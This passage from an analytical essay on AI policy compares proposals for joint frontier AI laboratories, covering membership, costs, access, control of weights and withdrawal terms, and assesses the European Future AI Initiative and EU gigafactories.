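Singapore's national programme instead built a recent version of SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on Qwen. For a model that works well in Malay or Tamil, adapting someone else's good model is usually cheaper than starting from nothing. A government that insists on building everything at home pays extra for independence, skills or pride, and we cannot tell which from its budget.

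A joint laboratory could build a model that serves Korean speakers well and guarantee South Korea a copy, but the model could not be entirely Korean. A government that wanted one that was would have little interest in joining.

### Why stated motives may mislead

The sceptic's evidence comes largely from what politicians say, and politicians have reasons to talk about security. It justifies spending and secrecy, and it makes critics look careless. A minister who asks for a billion euros for prestige will probably not get it. Leaders also seldom record pride as a motive, and few people get to question them about it directly, so historians are left with remarks like Bevin's about the Union Jack. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* reports a rare exception, in which Saddam Hussein's CIA interviewer said that Saddam had wanted nuclear weapons for prestige.

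Prestige can also be a means to security. O'Neill's definition of prestige includes perceived power. Barnhart (2013) finds that states that were recently humiliated in public are more likely to spend on prestige, to limit the resulting loss of influence. When such a state is nearly as influential as the dominant one, the dominant state matches its spending and the two start a race. Barnhart applies this to the Scramble for Africa and to the nuclear competition of the Cold War. The suspension of Fable 5 was arguably a public humiliation for Europe. If Barnhart is right, European governments could spend more on AI to recover their standing and still truthfully say that they are doing it for security.

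An AI company can bring its country influence by giving it another representative at meetings with world leaders, as the guest list at Evian shows. Mistral, Cohere and Japan's Sakana AI sent their chief executives to a lunch with the G7 leaders, although none of them had a model to match the Americans'. According to Bertuzzi, five American technology executives attended, compared with one for each of the other countries taking part.

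This reply weakens premise 4, because a government that seeks security may want prestige as a means to it. It gives less support to pooled prestige. If prestige is useful because others believe a country is capable, they must believe it of that country in particular. Germany, Italy and France each had a company at the lunch, whereas a joint laboratory would have had one chief executive to speak for all three. Pooling would still help countries with no such company, and it would help the group if its members agreed on what to ask for.

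### Evidence that would separate the motives

A firm guarantee of access to frontier models would be the best test of which goal matters most to a government. Suppose the United States signed a treaty that gave Canada its own copy of each leading American model. If Canada mainly wanted security, it should then spend less on its own frontier model. If it wanted status, it should keep funding that model, and if it wanted wealth, it should move the money to companies that could sell products based on the copies. The return of Fable 5 was not such a test, because the Commerce Department could impose the same restriction again.

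Negotiations over the European Future AI Initiative may be better evidence of what governments want than the speeches at its launch. Governments that want security are likely to argue over vetoes, copies of the model and what happens if a member leaves. Those that want wealth are likely to argue over contracts, patents and where graduates work. Those that want status are likely to care most about the laboratory's name, the nationality of its director and who announces its results. A dispute over the site would be less informative, because hosting the laboratory brings jobs and some physical control as well as attention.

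Secret spending would also be useful evidence, though it is hard to obtain. A large hidden budget for AI would suggest that a government wants security rather than prestige. Parliamentary auditors sometimes see such budgets years before historians do.

Researchers could also ask officials to choose between hypothetical projects that differ in cost, guaranteed access, jobs and public recognition. With enough answers, they could estimate how much access officials would give up to have their country's name on the model. Officials might slant their answers, as they do in speeches, but hiding a preference is harder across twenty such choices than in one interview.

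## Joint AI projects that offer more than credit

Besides recognition, a joint laboratory could offer governments a copy of the model, computing time or a say in who may use what it builds. Four detailed proposals for joint frontier AI depend on such benefits. Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, want middle powers to build a frontier model together. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a European laboratory with a few members from outside the EU. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Brundage proposes gradually merging the leading efforts into one civilian project.

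| | Abecassis and colleagues | Centre for Future Generations | Belfield | Brundage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Middle powers | EU states and close partners, including Britain, Switzerland and Canada | The United States, allies and companies | A few countries and companies at first, more later |
| Payment | Money, computing power, data or staff | €30–35 billion over three years from the EU, members and companies | Joint investment, starting with a pilot | Pooled expertise and computing power, with the finances undecided |
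| Main benefit | Guaranteed access to the model | Access according to membership tier, and research at home | Access to the model, with the United States first | Access to advanced AI and less military competition |
| Control of the weights | Founders decide | A board of national representatives | The US government, perhaps with copies in allied countries | Secure data centres, with many parties approving major decisions |
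| If a member loses a vote | Founders decide | It must accept a supermajority decision | Allies have no vote | Voting rules undecided |
| If a member leaves | Founders decide | Terms undecided, but members can expel one another | It can withdraw at any time | Terms undecided |

### Members and costs

Countries can save money by training a model together, because training costs the same however many people later use it. Ten members could each pay about a tenth. Each country would still have to pay to run the model for its own users, since extra users need extra computing power. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, although they caution that the method behind these figures is unreliable. A group of rich countries could afford that, but a laboratory also has to pay for staff, failed experiments and several large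 runs for each generation of models.

Pooling the computers these countries already own would still leave them far behind the United States. By the blueprint's count, in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, while the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000. The blueprint relies on planned European data centres and more efficient methods to narrow the gap. Another hope in the blueprint is that researchers will come home, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure would include a French researcher who has spent twenty years in California, so the number willing to move may be much lower.

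The Centre for Future Generations' plan would spend about €25 billion of its €30–35 billion budget on data centres. For comparison, the EU caps computing investment at €400 million for each of its "AI factories", public centres for start-ups and researchers. The budget covers three years and AI chips last about four, so governments would soon have to pay again. The Centre therefore recommends long commitments, citing CERN, whose members promise to fund the laboratory for seven years.

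One early supporter may have changed their mind about such spending. The commenter on Silicon Continent who had moved away from publicly funded competition at the frontier made the unverified claim of having co-written a proposal for a CERN for AI, possibly this one. The plan has five named authors, so one author's doubts would not mean that the organisation had changed its position.

The likely members of Belfield's project are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European allies, such as France and the Netherlands. They would promise to buy the next generation of AI chips before it went on sale. They would also build a computing cluster with private partners and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would decide whether to pay for a larger cluster, and they would make a similar decision every year or two, so no government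 would have to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at the start.

Brundage focuses more on the order of work than on money. Members would first develop secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety, and only then combine their efforts to build more capable AI. Otherwise, he argues, a thief could steal whatever they had just built.

### What members would receive

The blueprint offers companies in member countries guaranteed, cheap access to the joint model, which they could adapt for their own customers. It also suggests that access and licensing rights could depend on how much each country contributes, and cites CERN as a precedent. CERN charges rich members more, but it doesn't give Germany better access to its results than it gives Portugal. Contribution-based access would discourage members from paying as little as possible. It would also make the offer less attractive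 to a small country that wanted the joint model because it could not afford its own.

Computing time is easier to divide in this way, because two countries cannot use the same processor at once. A small member might reasonably accept a small share of the machines but ask why it could not have its own copy of the whole model.

The laboratory proposed by the Centre for Future Generations would spread its less sensitive research across many countries and have computing hubs in several of them. Full members would have votes and access to the more sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and see only the less sensitive work. At least a quarter of spending on staff and computing would go to basic research on making AI reliable and understandable.

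The United States would get the most from Belfield's partnership. He compares it to the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led programme that produced the F-35, in which allies have limited access and the US government gets the most advanced capabilities first. Allies could still use a frontier model and buy the project's older chips when it moved on to new ones. These terms are unequal, but in the simple model of the choice, a confident leader would join only if it got at least a third to a half of the strategic value.

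Allies also have bargaining power, because the United States needs companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan for its supply of advanced chips. Belfield thinks allies could threaten to draw on these companies for a project of their own, which might compete with an American one or at least slow it down. He considers this very much a second-best option, because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence against China.

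One benefit Brundage offers governments is in defence. As the joint project grew, an adversary's military AI would make up a smaller share of the world's AI, so each member could spend less on its own military AI. Countries that cannot build frontier models would also get access to advanced AI, though he thinks they would believe this only if the others made a serious commitment. He says he is unsure what to do about military uses, and he leaves open who could sell the results. Governments would probably want both questions answered before merging anything.

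### Control of the weights

Abecassis and colleagues leave control of the weights to the founding members, who could license the model, run it centrally or publish it. They argue that joint control makes it harder to withhold a technology from everyone else, because members with different interests would have to agree. This should reassure the members as a group more than it reassures a member that has quarrelled with the others.

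In the plan from the Centre for Future Generations, the board that controls the laboratory is made up of politicians' representatives rather than scientists or business leaders. Two expert panels advise the board, and managers handle the laboratory's daily operations. The plan justifies an openly political board on the ground that governments would otherwise exert their influence in secret. Under the tiered access described earlier, the laboratory would not share the weights of its most dangerous models, so members would depend on the board for access to the models they would probably want most.

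Belfield would put the computers in the United States and have the American national security community guard them. Users in allied countries could send queries to those computers, or the project could transfer the model's weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country to offer access there. He compares this to a central enrichment plant that sends reactor fuel to power stations under international inspection. Someone would have to check that the licence holders did not copy the model or retrain it for dangerous purposes.

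Since the suspension of Fable 5, allies have had good reason to insist on the transfer. With local copies, they could keep using the current model after a cut-off if they had enough computers to run it, though they might not get the next one.

Brundage wants security so tight that nobody could remove the weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. This would give most members some protection against one government seizing the best model, but they would not have a copy of it in their own countries. The project would share weaker versions more freely.

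### Outvoted members and departures

Belfield doubts that the project would make decisions by vote, because voting could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. He expects the US government to consult its allies and then decide. An ally that disagreed could object or withdraw, and the risk of withdrawals should keep American decisions broadly acceptable. But the Netherlands, which makes essential equipment for chip factories, could threaten to withdraw much more effectively than a country that contributed only money.

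Belfield's step-by-step funding would also make leaving fairly easy. Leicht's middle-power coalition would instead bind its members in advance, because Washington might try to tempt them away. Each approach suits its own coalition, though governments are more willing to join one they can leave.

The Centre for Future Generations suggests that major decisions could require two supermajorities, one among all full members and one among the founders. With 20 founders and a two-thirds threshold, blocking a decision in the founders' vote would take seven of them. By contrast, each of Urenco's founding governments has a veto. With so many members, individual vetoes might paralyse a laboratory, and the Centre's plan cites Russia's veto at the United Nations as a warning. Without a veto, though, a government could not be sure of stopping the laboratory from licensing a model to a country it considered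 hostile.

Members of this laboratory could also suspend a partner's voting rights, restrict its access to sensitive technology or expel it. The grounds for expulsion would include sharing technology without permission and deliberately obstructing the laboratory's mission. Under the rule on obstruction, partners might try to expel a government that repeatedly voted against releasing a risky model, even if that government believed it was defending the mission.

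Brundage worries that a member might vote for delay while secretly trying to catch up on its own. He suggests that randomly chosen people with no stake in any rival project could make some of the decisions. He would also test whether the project could divide its technical secrets among different teams, so that a defector would take only some of them. But he acknowledges that dividing them too much might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

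All these plans are vaguer about departures than the Urenco treaty, which sets a notice period and a lasting duty of secrecy. The founders of an AI laboratory would also have to decide whether a departing member must delete its copy of the model. Deletion would be hard to verify, because the member could have hidden another copy.

### Gigafactories

European governments have so far gone furthest in sharing computing power. In July 2026 the EU opened a call for proposals to build its planned gigafactories (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). According to the EAIF newsletter, the call offered up to €10 billion in public money for up to seven sites and aimed for more than €30 billion in total investment. Applications were due by 12 November, and the first sites should begin operating in 2027. In their blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues had expected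 five gigafactories by 2027, each with more than 100,000 advanced chips, which now looks optimistic.

Rights to use the machines will reportedly depend on how much each party contributes. This is close to how Airbus divided its returns, since computing hours are as easy to count as aircraft deliveries. But this arrangement may not give governments much. Public money would make up at most about a third of the planned investment, so if rights were strictly proportional to payments, private investors would control most of the computing time.

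Sharing computers also avoids the dispute over weights, because whoever trains a model on the shared machines can keep it. France could help pay for a gigafactory, and Mistral could use it to build a better French model. A smaller allocation of computing time, such as the award to the EUROPA consortium in June 2026, can help a team train a model, but on its own it doesn't give a government a copy of that model or a vote on its use.

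### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative goes further than the gigafactories because it includes a joint laboratory. The Élysée's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes it as a way to combine public computing capacity with private investment for "sovereign" European AI research. The founding states are France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg.

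Companies are due to provide most of the announced resources. Libnanews reports that private partners have committed €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The founding partners include AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. The announcement does not include a figure for the cash portion. Even if the full amount were cash, it would be €160 million a year, while Abecassis and colleagues expect a single leading training run to cost $2.8 billion in 2027.

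The governments may add 100 million hours of graphics-processor time each year, enough to keep about 11,400 processors running around the clock. That is roughly half the capacity of Jupiter, a German public supercomputer with 24,000 processors, and it would be less useful if the governments supplied it in small amounts at many sites. The contribution should be enough to test many new methods at moderate scale, but too little to match the largest American training runs.

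The governments would own the laboratory through a European digital infrastructure consortium, an EU legal form for joint digital projects. They plan to pool their computing time in this consortium, which other countries could join later. The laboratory would be a non-profit company that would hire the researchers, choose the projects and allocate computing time among them. A scientific committee will help choose the laboratory's director and first research topics. The committee includes Bernhard Schölkopf, a German machine-learning researcher, and, according to Super Express, Piotr Sankowski, who runs a Polish AI research institute. The academics and entrepreneurs on it serve as individuals and do not formally represent their countries.

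The founders have yet to settle the terms that matter most in the four proposals. They have not announced who may use the laboratory's models, whether it will publish the weights, or what happens to a country that leaves. The governments plan to reserve hours on public machines instead of building a new one together. This makes joining cheap, but a departing country could presumably take back its computing time at short notice.

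AMD's role also limits the project's independence. If Washington restricted chip sales to Europe, the laboratory could keep using the processors it already had access to but might struggle to replace them. Other projects face the same problem. The blueprint concedes that access to computing power currently means access to American chips.

### CERN's method or a first step

In some ways the European Future AI Initiative repeats what CERN's founders did when they pooled an accelerator and left out the reactor. According to Libnanews, it is meant for research too expensive for a university team and too far from the market for many investors. The laboratory plans to study models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for science, and its founders say they want open science. Mistral and other companies can keep selling AI, so the governments have pooled early research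 but left most commercial competition alone.

CERN's own physics model with Mistral, announced in October 2026, fits the pattern even better. Physicists would benefit from a good model for their field, and Mistral would gain experience. No government has to give up a national AI project for it, and none is likely to depend on it for cyber defence.

The comparison with CERN is less convincing for the European laboratory's research, because military uses would be harder to exclude from it than a reactor was from CERN's. A model that predicts how a scene will change after an action could help steer a factory robot or an armed drone. The laboratory's founders have also not yet chosen the licences that would make open science as binding there as it is at CERN.

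The initiative can also be read as a first step towards a European frontier capability. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a joint laboratory for frontier models that should reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. The governments launched it alongside more commercial plans. HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii* reports that the seven states hope to encourage a new generation of start-ups, and that the European Commission is working on a fund that could buy stakes in AI and chip companies.

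A joint project could start small and grow later. Belfield points out that CERN grew one accelerator at a time, each larger and more expensive than the last. Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a partnership that failed to reach the frontier would leave its members with trained staff, good data and public bodies better able to use AI. They also think that further progress may depend on new methods as well as larger computers, in which case a modest laboratory could find something important.

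On its published terms, the initiative looks more like CERN than a frontier project. It has too little computing power to compete directly with the leading companies, and its announced topics are not close to the products they sell. It could still pursue both open science and strategic capability, but a success could force the governments to choose between them. If the laboratory discovered a much cheaper way to train powerful models, publishing it would be consistent with open science, but a government worried about dependence would want to keep it for the members. A decision to restrict licences or concentrate the computing power at one secure site would be a sign that the governments had chosen capability.

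### Red lines and inspections

A joint laboratory could distract governments from limiting dangerous AI. Diplomats might achieve more by negotiating red lines, meaning agreed bans on certain kinds of AI development or use, and arranging inspections to enforce them. A European laboratory would not restrain American or Chinese companies, and the added competition might make them hurry. Ministers who had spent billions on a laboratory might resist rules that slowed it down.

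Supporters can reply that a joint project would help create what inspectors need. Belfield pairs his partnership with an international agency to monitor AI regulation and an agreement to keep advanced chips from countries that refuse its safeguards. Partners in a joint project would have to tell one another when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use. They could share some of this information with a rival government to reassure it that they were not preparing a surprise attack. Brundage would begin with chips that are hard to tamper with, and the Centre for Future Generations suggests research on hardware that can help verify how people use AI chips.

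But much of this help might arrive late. Belfield thinks the risk of espionage is too high to admit an adversary such as China, and he leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases. Brundage expects AI to advance faster once the members start pooling their work on capabilities, although he thinks even a relatively reckless version of his plan may be safer than today's competition. Someone who believes governments need firm limits within a few years could accept the supporters' reply and still want to negotiate those limits first.

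The objection matters less for the European Future AI Initiative, because a laboratory of that size should not take up much of its founders' diplomatic effort. It is more serious for the large projects that Belfield and Brundage propose, because the United States would have to lead or join them, and any agreement on inspections would also need its participation.
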